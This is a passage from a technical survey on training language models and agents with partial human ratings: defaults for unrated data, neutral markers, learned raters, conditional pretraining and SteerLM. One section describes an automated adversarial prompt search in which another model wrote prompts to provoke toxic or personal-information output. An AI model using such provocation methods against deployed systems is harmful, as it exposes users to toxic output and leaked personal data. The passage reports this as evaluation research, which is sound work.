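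| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

UDS did worse than the rated data alone in two of the seven rows, for different reasons. With expert rated data and mediocre unrated data, true rewards did no better than zeros, so the false rewards can't be the cause. With mediocre rated data and random unrated data, true rewards raised the score to 38.9, while zeros lowered it to 9.9. The unrated records in this second case were too poor to learn good behaviour from, and the rated ones already covered a fair range of situations, so adding the unrated records with zero rewards introduced bias and had little benefit.

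The other experiments show the same pattern. On four simulated tasks of opening and closing doors and drawers, UDS succeeded in 56.4 percent of trials on average, compared with 33.4 percent for training on the rated data alone and 41.0 percent for a learned reward model. Selecting which unrated records to use raised the average to 71.2 percent. About 60 percent of the unrated data had succeeded at the task, so most of the zeros were wrong. But when the door-opening task came with 152,000 mediocre rated records instead of 2,000, there was little sampling error left to reduce. UDS never succeeded in that setting, while training on the rated data alone succeeded in 14.8 percent of trials.

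A plausible explanation for the learned reward model's weak results is that it overestimates some rewards and underestimates others, and a program that maximises reward will favour the actions whose reward is overestimated. Labelling unrated examples with zero never overestimates their reward, provided that zero is the lowest possible reward. Later methods try to avoid overestimation while still using predicted rewards. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fits a reward model to the rated data and subtracts a penalty for the model's uncertainty. This provably improves on discarding the unrated data as long as that data is of at least moderate size or quality. In the version that cuts rewards off at zero, a record whose predicted reward is very uncertain gets a reward of zero, as in UDS, while a record with little uncertainty keeps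 most of its predicted reward. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns a lower bound on the reward, and argues that this is simpler than being cautious about long-run values or about what each action leads to.

### What does not carry over to language models

The result about random rating holds for both kinds of training, since a constant factor drops out of both. Most of the other reasons UDS works have no counterpart in marker-conditioned training.

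The largest gains in the table come from combining poor rated data with expert unrated data. A conservative algorithm stays close to the behaviour in its log, so a million expert records improve the policy even if all of them have a reward of zero. In the bound, these records raise the return of the policy that produced the log. Marker-conditioned training has the opposite effect with excellent unrated text, because it attaches the text to the negative marker and the developer then generates under the positive one.

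The algorithm can also use the reward in one record to value another. An unrated record of a robot crossing the first half of a maze has a reward of zero, but the algorithm can still assign the crossing a high value because the halfway point leads to the exit, where a rated record has a reward. This probably accounts for much of the result in one of the maze tasks, where UDS raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7. A complete response to a prompt, however, has no later record to take value from. If a good response is marked negative, training with the likelihood loss provides no way to identify it as good.

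The two kinds of training also respond differently to selective rating. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally common, with approval rates of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. If raters see 10 percent of A and 20 percent of B, the products s · g are 0.09 and 0.06. A program that maximises reward still gives A every time. A model conditioned on the positive marker gives A 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if answers were rated at random. If raters see 40 percent of B, its product rises to 0.12. The maximiser then gives B every time, and the marker-conditioned model gives it 57 percent of the time. The maximiser changes its answer only when selection is strong enough to reverse the order of the products, while the marker-conditioned model shifts gradually as s changes.

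It is also unclear how much the rewards mattered. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true rewards. These agents still did well on many standard datasets. The paper attributes this to conservative algorithms, which try to stay within the recorded data for as long as possible, and to the data, which often make this a good policy. For example, recordings of Hopper stop when the robot falls over, so staying within the data means staying upright. On a running robot whose recordings all had the same length, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than plain imitation. UDS was also tested on Hopper, so this effect may partly explain its scores there.

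Li, Misra and colleagues tested Decision Transformer, the closest of their methods to marker-conditioned training, and found it mostly insensitive to the rewards. They suggest this may be because it doesn't explicitly maximise them. This doesn't show that wrong markers are harmless. If every reward is zero, every example has the same target return, and the model imitates the whole dataset. That works when the dataset is good, but a developer who needs markers has data that is partly bad.

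Finally, the argument against learned rewards is weaker for language models trained this way. They imitate the examples marked positive and don't search for responses that a reward model overrates, so a wrong prediction by the reward model adds one bad example to those they imitate.

### Choosing which examples to rate

A developer with a limited budget for ratings can choose which examples to have rated. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Which Rewards Matter?*, using UDS as the learning method. Their programs chose a limited number of situations in small games and mazes, received the true rewards for those, and used a default reward (zero or the minimum) everywhere else.

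No simple strategy for choosing which situations to rate was best in every case. In a maze of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, where the highest possible return was 1.0, rating a random half of the situations gave a return of 0.7. Favouring the situations that were most common in the log gave 0.2, because the log contained few trips through the passage. In a simple graph with a maximum return of 8.0, favouring common situations did better than choosing at random, with returns of 7.2 and 6.0. A strategy that began with common situations and moved towards those leading to high estimated value generally did well when the rating budget was larger.

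Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best possible sets of ratings and looked for what they had in common. These sets favoured situations along the best route and nearby ones from which the program could recover after a slip. They also included traps early on. If the default reward is zero and a trap's reward is negative, an unrated trap looks harmless, which would explain why rating it is so valuable.

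A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026), trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to fill in the missing rewards. Its method, SURE, picks records to rate if the model is unsure of their reward and the current policy can reach situations of high estimated value from them. In a medium-sized maze, SURE needed ratings for 0.20 percent of the situations to reach 95 percent of the return with full feedback, compared with 2.25 percent for random selection and 1.96 percent for selection by uncertainty alone. For a simulated running robot, the figures were 0.71, 7.06 and 2.49 percent. The ratings in both studies were rewards from the environment, so they lacked the disagreements and mistakes of human raters.

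When unrated examples get the negative marker by default, only approvals change the training data. A bad response already has the negative marker, so rating it has no effect, and there is no equivalent of labelling the traps. A developer might therefore send raters the responses that look most promising. If this raised the approval rate from 60 to 90 percent, 1,000 ratings would yield 900 positive examples instead of 600. But s would then depend on the response, and the positive marker would come to mean "good, and of the kind that looked promising".

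Choosing by prompt avoids this problem. The developer can choose the prompts that matter most, or those where the model's answers vary most in quality, and have people rate a random sample of the responses to each. Every response to a given prompt then has the same chance of being rated, so s cancels as before.

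## A separate marker, or none, for unrated examples

A developer can also train on unrated text without marking it as good or bad, which avoids having to guess q. The 600 approved responses get the positive marker, the 400 rejected ones get the negative marker, and the other 9,000 get a neutral marker that means only that nobody rated them. Leaving those 9,000 without any marker has nearly the same effect.

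In the running example, the three default rules sort the responses like this:

| Unrated responses get | Under the positive marker | Under the negative marker | Under the neutral marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| the positive marker | 9,600, of which 62.5% good | 400, all bad | none |
| the negative marker | 600, all good | 9,400, of which 57.4% good | none |
| the neutral marker | 600, all good | 400, all bad | 9,000, of which 60% good |

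The last row is the only one in which all 1,000 ratings change the training data. The 9,000 neutral responses still train the model's general ability, but under a marker the developer doesn't intend to use.

### Selective rating

The positive marker goes to the same 600 responses as under the negative default, and a response's chance of getting it is again s · g. A perfectly trained model would therefore write the same text under the positive marker with either rule, and selective rating would distort that text in the same way.

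In the earlier example, where raters read 750 of 5,000 short responses and 250 of 5,000 long ones, short responses still make up three quarters of the positively marked text. Responses with the neutral marker are distributed in proportion to p(y | x) · (1 − s), which gives 4,250 short responses and 4,750 long ones, so a model generating under that marker would also be slightly skewed, writing long answers a little too often.

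An advantage of the neutral rule is that s drops out when the two rated markers are compared, even if s varies between responses. The chance of a positive marker, s · g, divided by the chance of a negative one, s · (1 − g), is g/(1 − g). In the example, three quarters of the approved responses (450 of 600) and three quarters of the rejected ones (300 of 400) are short, so the contrast between the markers reflects quality and not length. Under the negative default, the same ratio is s · g/(1 − s · g), which still depends on s. This matters for guidance, which uses the contrast directly. The contrast gives no information about kinds of response that nobody rated.

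### What has to transfer

The neutral rule assumes that what the model learns under the neutral marker will also be available under the positive one, which replaces an assumption about the unrated text itself. For example, if the only response in the dataset that explains how to renew a Peruvian passport is unrated, the model should still be able to explain the procedure under the positive marker.

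There is some reason to expect this. With random rating, the neutral marker stands for the data as a whole, and

p(y | x, positive) = p(y | x, neutral) · g(x, y) / ḡ(x),

where ḡ(x) is the average approval rate of responses to x. If 60 percent of the responses to a prompt are good and the rest are bad, the positive marker should multiply the probability of every good response by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and reduce that of every bad one to zero. The approved responses only need to teach this adjustment, and the unrated ones can teach everything else.

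But the loss doesn't guarantee this division. The model could memorise the 600 approved responses or ignore the marker. Ignoring the marker adds only log(1/0.6) = 0.51 to the loss on an approved response, spread over all of its tokens, whereas giving a single word a probability of 0.01 when it should be 0.5 adds 3.9. The model will therefore learn a great deal about language before it gains much from using the marker.

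It is hard to extrapolate from small tests how many approved examples are enough. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with a small share of text dense in facts. They found that what a model learns from the small share does not always grow smoothly as that share increases. They studied facts rather than preference markers, but their results are a reason to doubt that halving the number of ratings would always halve the effect.

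Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, examined transfer in the opposite direction, from tagged examples to untagged use. They generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each made by choosing one of two alternatives at each of five levels of rules. In half of the training examples, tags at the start named the rules at one, three or all five levels. The other half had only mask tokens there, which served as neutral markers. At test time, every prompt had mask tokens, and the model had to complete a sentence grammatically.

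With prompts of five tokens, a model trained entirely without tags succeeded 81 percent of the time. The success rate was 80 percent with tags for one level, 7 percent with tags for three levels, and zero with tags for all five. With prompts of 25 tokens, all the tagged models did at least as well as the untagged one. Higuchi and colleagues explain the failures by showing that the heavily tagged models could not infer from a short prompt which grammar was in use, even though half of their training examples had required this.

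A marker with two or three values contains about as much information as a one-level tag, which did negligible damage. But the result suggests that with detailed markers, such as long written critiques, a user who leaves out the critique and asks a brief question may get a worse answer than an ordinary model would give.

### A neutral token, no token, and random removal

If the developer uses a neutral token, every training example has a marker, and the model may do worse on prompts without one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports this effect in models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of web text, with each page's web address as a tag. When used without tags, a model trained only on tagged pages averaged 50.3 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a model that had never seen tags. A developer who uses a neutral token should therefore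 include a marker in every request.

The developer must also decide whether to train the model to write the neutral token. A model trained to predict markers in the running example would learn to write "neutral" nine times out of ten, which is not useful. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a compromise used in an open model with tags for content type, language, domain and source. Its developers trained the model to predict the tags at first and later masked them from the loss, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use them.

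If unrated examples have no marker, the model learns to write normally when the marker is absent. This suits fine-tuning especially well because the pretraining text had no markers, so training on the 9,000 unrated responses continues what the model already does. But the absence of a marker means "unknown" only if rejected responses have a marker of their own. In the robot system *Meituan-Robotics-0*, described earlier, segments have either the positive marker or none, so an unmarked segment may be one that the system evaluated and did not favour.

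An extra token at the start of a text can also affect a model, whatever the token means. Higuchi and colleagues used mask tokens partly for this reason, so that all their sequences had the same length. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), which compares web addresses, quality scores and topics as tags, includes a control in which every document begins with an empty pair of tag symbols. A comparison between rated text with a marker and unrated text without one needs a similar control.

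Random removal deletes the marker from some rated examples during training. If the chance of removal is δ, the unmarked text has the distribution

p(y | x) · [1 − s · (1 − δ)],

up to a constant. The positive marker's distribution keeps its shape, since removal multiplies s · g by the same factor 1 − δ everywhere. With δ = 0.1, about 540 responses keep the positive marker, 360 keep the negative one, and 9,100 are unmarked. Removal therefore uses up a tenth of the scarce positive examples. If training passes over the data several times, the developer can draw new removals on each pass, so most rated responses appear with their marker on most passes and without it on others.

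When every example in a dataset has a marker, randomly removing some markers teaches the model to work without one. Amin and colleagues used removal for this purpose with their robots. In the running example, the model already has 9,000 unmarked responses, so another 100 add little. Removal helps there because the model sees the same response with and without its marker, which links marked and unmarked text. This should help most when the rated examples differ in kind from the unrated ones, for example when people rated chat responses and the rest of the data is web pages. The disadvantage is that a rejected response without its marker becomes ordinary training text.

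In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) also remove markers at random, a step they call marker dropout. They add the markers to fine-tuning data so that a model can do better on rare kinds of requests. The markers come from rules, known features of a dataset, and a language model that tags the examples.

The timing of untagged examples also matters. In the study of web addresses, a model trained throughout on a mix of 90 percent tagged and 10 percent untagged pages averaged 56.4 without tags at test time. A model trained only on tagged pages for the first 90 percent of training and only on untagged pages for the last 10 percent averaged 56.7 under the same conditions. The gap is small, and each figure comes from a single training run, but the mixed version also scored lower than the ordinary model on one of the science tests, 72.5 against 75.1. Tags still had an effect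 after the untagged final phase. Adding a suitable invented web address to each test raised the average from 56.7 to 57.2, but hardly affected an ordinary model.

None of these designs should group text that a person rated as middling with text that nobody rated. In *NANO* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), people rate sentences on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and a sentence's weight in the language model's loss grows with its distance from that midpoint. On a five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 5 have a weight of 1, ratings of 2 and 4 have 0.5, and a rating of 3 has zero, so the model learns nothing from sentences rated 3. Zero weight would be a poor choice for 9,000 unrated responses, most of which are good. Conversely, giving the neutral marker to text rated as middling would make the marker partly a judgement of quality.

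### Tagging part of a pretraining corpus

Google's PaLM 2 language model (2023) is an early large-scale example of partial tagging. Its developers added control tokens for toxicity to a small share of the pretraining data. They identified toxic text with Perspective API, an automated scoring service, so the tokens did not record individual human judgments. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the design worked. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also reviews other developers' disclosures, criticizes Google for giving too little detail about the control tokens. Google did not state the toxicity threshold or the unit of text it scored. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, cited PaLM 2 as a precedent for an open project that used a model to write descriptive tags for web documents. One of the project's released models had 7 billion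 parameters and was fine-tuned on about 2 million tagged examples.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested marking only the reliable text. They trained a model on invented biographies containing facts such as a person's birth date, university and employer. One eighth of the tokens came from people who each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths came from junk biographies, drawn from 100 million other people. So few of these people appeared even once that the model could learn almost nothing about them. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of knowledge about the first group the model stored per parameter.

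The junk reduced this capacity by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. Capacity was still three times lower when the model saw each person in the useful biographies 300 times. When every useful biography began with a special token and the junk had none, capacity fell only by a factor of two at 100 exposures and did not fall at 300. Junk that repeated the same few facts over and over did no harm, even without the token.

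A model can learn to favour marked text without any marker on the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li report the same benefit from adding a unique special token to every piece of junk instead. They doubt that this would be useful in practice, because junk often comes from many websites and is hard to give a unique identifier. In the experiment that marked useful text, every useful biography had the token, whereas raters in the running example find only a tenth of the good responses. The unmarked text was also worthless by design, so the model lost nothing by neglecting it. Unrated responses, however, are the main source of a model's general ability, and a model that learned to pay less attention to them would lose some of that ability.

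The study of web addresses tested partial tagging on real text, where the untagged part is useful. Two versions kept only the most common addresses, which covered 42 and 65 percent of the text, and tagged all other pages "unknown". Without tags at test time, they scored about 56.4, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for full tagging, so most of the benefit remained even when a large part of the corpus had a neutral marker. Replacing each address with a random string did not change the result for full tagging, which suggests that the tags help by showing which pages belong together. However, a web address is not a quality rating, and these tests measured knowledge and reasoning, not whether people liked the output.

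Quality markers may not speed up learning in this way, because they are so coarse. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with a combination of fine-grained tags needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but coarse tags for quality or domain made no noticeable difference when placed before the text. On this evidence, a developer who adds positive, negative and neutral markers should expect better control over the output but not count on gains in general knowledge.

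### Introspective Training

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, provides the most direct comparison of full and partial quality labelling. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores each training document on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 5, which becomes a text label from "low" to "high" at the start of the document. At test time, the prompt begins with one of these labels.

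Cui and colleagues took a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and continued its training on about 106 billion tokens from Dolmino, a general mixture they had adjusted to contain more structured material such as mathematics and code. They trained one version without labels, one with labels on every document, and one with labels only on a set of mathematics and code documents that made up 15 percent of the data. The version without labels had the same choice of prefixes at test time, so prompting alone can't explain the differences.

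| Test | No labels | All documents labelled | Only mathematics and code labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.7 | 68.5 | 41.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 39.6 | 39.8 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 37.2 | 39.5 | 50.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 52.5 | 56.4 | 60.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.9 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Average of all eight tests | 46.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 |

The two averages are almost equal, but full labelling owes its score mainly to GSM8K, whose training questions are part of Dolmino. Cui and colleagues think the labels on those questions directly reinforced performance on the test. Without GSM8K, the averages are 49.3 for no labels, 51.1 for full labelling and 54.7 for partial labelling. Cui and colleagues suggest that labels on sources such as scraped web pages are noisier and dilute the signal. If so, leaving a document unlabelled is better than labelling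 it badly, which is the main argument for a neutral marker.

They also trained a model of the same size from scratch on Dolmino, labelling only the mathematics and code. Its average score was 48.7, compared with 43.1 without labels. GSM8K rose from 35.8 to 50.2, MATH from 42.2 to 53.9, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, from 40.4 to 42.7, while the score on a test of science questions fell from 58.1 to 56.1. Because this model had no earlier training, most of its general knowledge must have come from the unlabelled 85 percent of the data, and it could still use that knowledge when the prompt began with a label. This is good evidence for the transfer that the neutral rule requires, but the labelled part probably contained around 16 billion tokens, far more than 600 rated responses would.

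The gains were less consistent in other experiments. In a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens, further training on labelled code produced a HumanEval score 10.3 points higher than the same training without labels, but an MBPP score 4.7 points lower. In supervised fine-tuning on three datasets, the labels raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the data, which other people had already selected for quality, so its examples differed less in quality.

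Without a label at test time, the NVIDIA model performed about as well as one trained without labels. This was true even after continued training in which every document had a label, whereas performance dropped sharply in the study of web addresses. The difference is probably because the NVIDIA model had first trained on 95 billion unlabelled tokens and had learned to work without a label.

When only some documents are labelled, it is also unclear what the model learned from the labels. In the third version, any label shows that a document belongs to the selected mathematics and code, so the prefix may help partly by indicating the source. A control that gave all those documents the same meaningless tag would separate the effect of source from that of quality. The paper's results give some reason to doubt that quality explains the whole benefit, since performance on code did not rise steadily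 with the quality label. Cui and colleagues suggest that the scoring instructions, written for general prose, reward code that looks conventional.

A language model produced the labels in all these experiments. Labeling 15 percent of a large corpus this way takes little compute compared with training, but no team of human raters could label that much text. Nobody checked in these experiments whether people would have agreed with the scores.

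## Estimating the missing marker from a learned rater or from the data's source

Unlike a default rule, a learned rater bases the marker on what the response contains. The developer trains the rater on the 1,000 rated responses and marks the other 9,000 with its predictions, which puts most of the good text under the positive marker and most of the bad text under the negative one. The developer no longer has to assume a value for q, but must assume that the patterns the rater found in the rated responses also hold in the rest.

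### Training and applying a rater

The developer holds back part of the rated data, say 200 of the 1,000 responses, and trains the rater on the other 800. The rater takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that a person would approve. The developer then picks a threshold such as 0.5 and compares the resulting markers with the human verdicts on the 200 held-back responses. If they agree often enough, the rater scores the 9,000 unrated responses. Those at or above the threshold get the positive marker, and the rest get the negative one. The 1,000 rated responses keep the markers that people gave them.

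Suppose the rater is right about 85 percent of good responses and 85 percent of bad ones. The unrated data contains 5,400 good responses and 3,600 bad ones, so the rater marks 4,590 good and 540 bad responses positive, and 810 good and 3,060 bad responses negative. Adding the human verdicts gives these totals:

| Marker | Good responses | Bad responses | Total | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5,190 | 540 | 5,730 | 90.6% |
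| Negative | 810 | 3,460 | 4,270 | 81.0% |

The positive marker is more reliable than the negative one because good responses are more common here, not because the rater is more accurate on them. If only 30 percent of responses were good (q = 0.3), the same rater's positive markers would be correct 75.4 percent of the time and its negative markers 93.4 percent. The reliability of the markers therefore depends on the share of good responses as well as the rater's accuracy.

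The rater gives more than nine times as many positive examples as the negative or neutral default, but 540 of them are bad. The positive default gives 9,600, of which 3,600 are bad. A good response is 6.4 times as likely as a bad one to get the positive marker with the rater, compared with only 1.11 times as likely with the positive default.

The 85 percent figure is an estimate. With 200 held-back responses, about 120 of them good and 80 bad, the standard error is 3 to 4 percentage points for each kind. A rater that scores 85 percent in the test could easily be right 80 or 90 percent of the time.

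A learned rater can also correct for selective rating, which the default rules can't. It learns only from rated responses, so it estimates the share of those that people approve of. For a given prompt and response, this share is s · g / s = g, where s is the chance of a rating and g is the chance of approval. The chance of a rating cancels even if it varies with the text. If people read 750 short responses and 250 long ones and approve of 60 percent of each, a good rater will give the two kinds similar scores, and the positive marker will not favor short answers as it did under the default rules. This works only if people rated some responses of every kind, and only if their opinion of a response didn't affect whether they rated it. In practice, learned raters also fit imperfectly and tend to be most accurate on the kinds of text most common in the rated sample.

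### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A rater is calibrated if its scores match approval rates, so that people approve of 70 percent of the responses with a score of 0.7. If the rater is calibrated, its average score over the 9,000 unrated responses estimates q, and its average over those above the threshold estimates the fraction of new positive markers that are correct. A rater can rank responses well without being calibrated. If people approve of only 75 percent of the held-back responses that score around 0.9, the developer can treat 0.9 as 0.75 and adjust the other scores in the same way.

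With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 gives each response its more likely marker and so minimises the number of mistakes. But marking a bad response positive does more harm than marking a good one negative, because the model learns to write the bad response, whereas the good one is only wasted. This is a reason to set a higher threshold, provided that enough positive examples remain.

Suppose that 2,940 of the 3,000 highest-scoring unrated responses are good. If the developer raises the threshold so that only these 3,000 unrated responses pass, a total of 3,600 responses have the positive marker, and 98.3 percent of them are good. The 2,130 responses between the old and new thresholds, 1,650 of them good, get the negative marker, and its accuracy drops from 81.0 to 61.6 percent. The developer could instead give these 2,130 the neutral marker. The positive marker would be as accurate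 as under the new threshold, and the negative marker would be as accurate as under the old one.

A threshold also changes what the positive marker means when people disagree. In the first example, answer A made up 30 percent of the responses and had a 90 percent approval rate, while B had a 30 percent approval rate. A model trained on individual human verdicts would give A 56 percent of the time. If a rater predicted both approval rates exactly, a threshold of 0.5 would mark every copy of A positive and every copy of B negative, so the model would always give A. A threshold of 0.2 would mark every copy of both answers positive, so the model would give A 30 percent of the time, as it would without markers. A developer who wants to reproduce the human verdicts can draw each marker at random, making it positive with a probability equal to the score.

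### Errors that don't average out

Two raters with the same accuracy can produce very different training data. Suppose that half of the unrated responses are short and half are long, that 60 percent of each kind are good, and that the rater tends to score long ones too highly. It correctly marks 95 percent of good long responses but only 75 percent of good short ones, and 75 percent of bad long responses but 95 percent of bad short ones. Its accuracy is still 85 percent on both good and bad responses. But 59 percent of the responses it marks positive are long, as are five-sixths of its false positives. A model trained on these markers will write longer answers than people prefer, and its bad answers will mostly be long.

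Such errors are hardest to notice in text unlike the rated sample. If a third of the unrated responses are about programming and the rated sample contains none, the rater's scores on that third might be no better than a coin toss. Half of the 3,000 programming responses would get the positive marker, and 60 percent of those would be good, the same share as without a rater. Over the whole dataset, 82.6 percent of positive markers would be correct instead of 90.6 percent. The test on held-back responses would still show 85 percent accuracy, because those responses come from the rated sample, which contains no programming.

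The developer can estimate the learned rater's error rate by having people rate a new random sample of the responses it has marked. Two hundred ratings of positively marked responses give the error rate for that group to within about two percentage points. Splitting the sample by subject or length would show which kinds of responses have the most errors, but the estimate for each kind would be less precise.

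### Pretraining with automatic scores

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested marker-conditioned training throughout pretraining, using a rater's score for every sentence or line of the data. Their models were very small by present standards. Each had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the language's official style guide. The first two used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files.

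Nobody rated any of this text by hand. For toxicity, the only human judgement came through Detoxify, a classifier trained on labelled online comments. Korbak and colleagues split the documents into sentences before scoring them, so that the text would be more like those short comments. Scrubadub found personal information by matching patterns and used a small language model to recognise names. For code, a style checker counted violations of PEP8. Its counts are reliable, but code can follow PEP8 and still be wrong, so a perfect style score is a poor substitute for a programmer's approval.

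On the toxicity task, a sentence got the positive marker only if Detoxify put its chance of being toxic at or below 0.00056, so even a sentence rated 99.9 percent likely to be harmless got the negative marker. On the other two tasks, a single violation was enough to lose the positive marker. Korbak and colleagues left the marker off a random 1 percent of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate text, they prompted the model with the positive marker and blocked it from producing the negative one.

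The paper compared this method with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways to use the same scores. Filtering deletes documents whose average score is too low and repeats the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of low-scoring text. Reward-weighted regression gives each sentence a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but replaces the score with the difference between the score and its predicted value.

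The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with the raters used in training. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with markers, nearly thirteen times lower. The score with markers was still falling at the end of training. Markers also gave the lowest score for personal information, while filtering did slightly better than markers on code style. Both weighted regressions reduced the scores only a little.

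Using the same raters for training and testing is the main weakness of these results. If Detoxify misses politely worded insults, the model can write them under the positive marker and the test will miss them too. The researchers also chose each method's settings, including the threshold, partly by how well the model's samples scored. The results are strong evidence that a model can learn from markers to score well with a rater, but they don't show how often people would have agreed with those scores.

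### Adversarial prompts and general ability

Text written without a prompt is an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, they had another language model, InstructGPT, write new prompts in the style of the most successful ones so far. After the last round, the marker-trained models' average scores for toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than those of the ordinary models. The scores were still rising, so a longer search would probably have found prompts that provoked worse output.

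Results on the worst single prompts were less favourable. For toxicity, the most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 against the marker-trained model. But the marker-trained model did worse on personal information. A list of email addresses led it to write 0.058 pieces of personal information per character, while the worst prompt for the ordinary model led to 0.036. A prompt full of negative text is strong evidence about what comes next, and the marker doesn't always outweigh it.

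The cost in general ability was small on most tests. One measure was how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, a far larger model. By this measure, markers gave the best combination of low toxicity and general ability, and no other method beat them on both counts in the other two tasks. Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called GLUE, with these average scores:

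| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Markers | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Differences of less than a point are within the variation between fine-tuning runs, so markers did about as well as ordinary training here. On code, all the methods that used scores, including markers, solved fewer problems than ordinary pretraining at 10 attempts per problem, and only filtering caught up at 100 attempts. Markers did no better than filtering or the two weighted regressions. The models trained with markers also produced somewhat less varied text on the toxicity and personal-information tasks.

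### Markers during pretraining or afterwards

Most developers use human feedback only after pretraining. To compare this with using feedback from the start, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed half or nine tenths of their pretraining and added markers for the remaining 1.66 billion or about 300 million tokens, respectively. The scores on personal information were 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with markers for the second half, and 0.0023 with markers for the last tenth. It took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to raise the score of the model trained with markers from the start to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one round.

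This supports using markers throughout training, but the models with later markers also saw fewer marked tokens, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback. Adding the two new tokens to a trained model also set it back for the first 100 million tokens, a large part of the shorter run. The published comparison covers only supervised fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the standard method for chatbots at the time, but left it out because their version wasn't competitive.

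For a developer with few human ratings, the more useful lesson may be that people need to rate only enough text to train and check a small rater, which can then score an entire pretraining corpus cheaply. The toxicity experiment required even less human work because it used existing ratings of a different kind of text.

### SteerLM

Fine-tuning data for chatbots often mixes human-rated and unrated conversations. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied a learned rater to such a mixture. In it, 48,800 conversations came from Open Assistant, a public project whose volunteers had rated each response on qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. Another 348,600 came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has no such ratings.

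Their rater is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes a line of text with seven scores from 0 to 9, including one for overall quality. This line serves as the marker. A second model then learns to generate each response from its prompt and scores. At generation, the operators set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other scores to 0. Finally, the second model writes new responses with the quality score set to 9, the rater scores them, and the second model trains on them with the scores they actually received.

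Dong and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to a model with 43 billion parameters. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 questions, and the result is a percentage of the total that ChatGPT 3.5 received in the same comparison:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Rated conversations, no markers | 79.7 |
| Markers from human ratings | 96.2 |
| Further restricted to the 3,400 top-rated samples | 98.1 |
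| Markers from the rater's predictions | 102.7 |
| Unrated conversations added, with predicted markers | 103.7 |
| Training on the model's own rescored responses | 104.2 |

Most of the gain came from adding markers to data that people had already rated. Adding the unrated conversations, which outnumbered the rated ones by more than seven to one, raised the score by only one point. That step also added 910 examples about the model's identity, and a one-point difference on 80 questions could easily be chance. SteerLM therefore shows that the procedure can be applied to a large unrated dataset without obvious harm, but it is weak evidence that labelling the unrated data helped.

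The gain of 4.6 points from replacing human ratings with predicted ones is more surprising. Dong and colleagues attribute it to noise in the human ratings, since volunteers misread instructions and some give full marks more readily than others. The rater can average over such differences. It also always outputs its most likely score, which removes disagreement about the same kind of response from the markers, as the threshold did in the example of answers A and B. If this explanation is right, a developer might get better results by also replacing the human verdicts on the 1,000 rated responses with predictions. But a rater trained on 1,000 verdicts would be less accurate than one trained on 48,800 conversations, and replacing the verdicts would introduce its errors into the only part of the data that people had checked.

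The grading also somewhat favours SteerLM, because GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher marks and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM to ChatGPT 3.5, with an estimated win rate of 59 percent, but the uncertainty ranges of the two models overlapped heavily. In a separate test, the markers controlled at least one quality, toxicity. Raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 on prompts meant to provoke bad answers raised the average toxicity score from 0.063 to 0.104. Perspective API produced these scores, so this result does not depend on SteerLM's own rater.

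### Later versions and a failed replication

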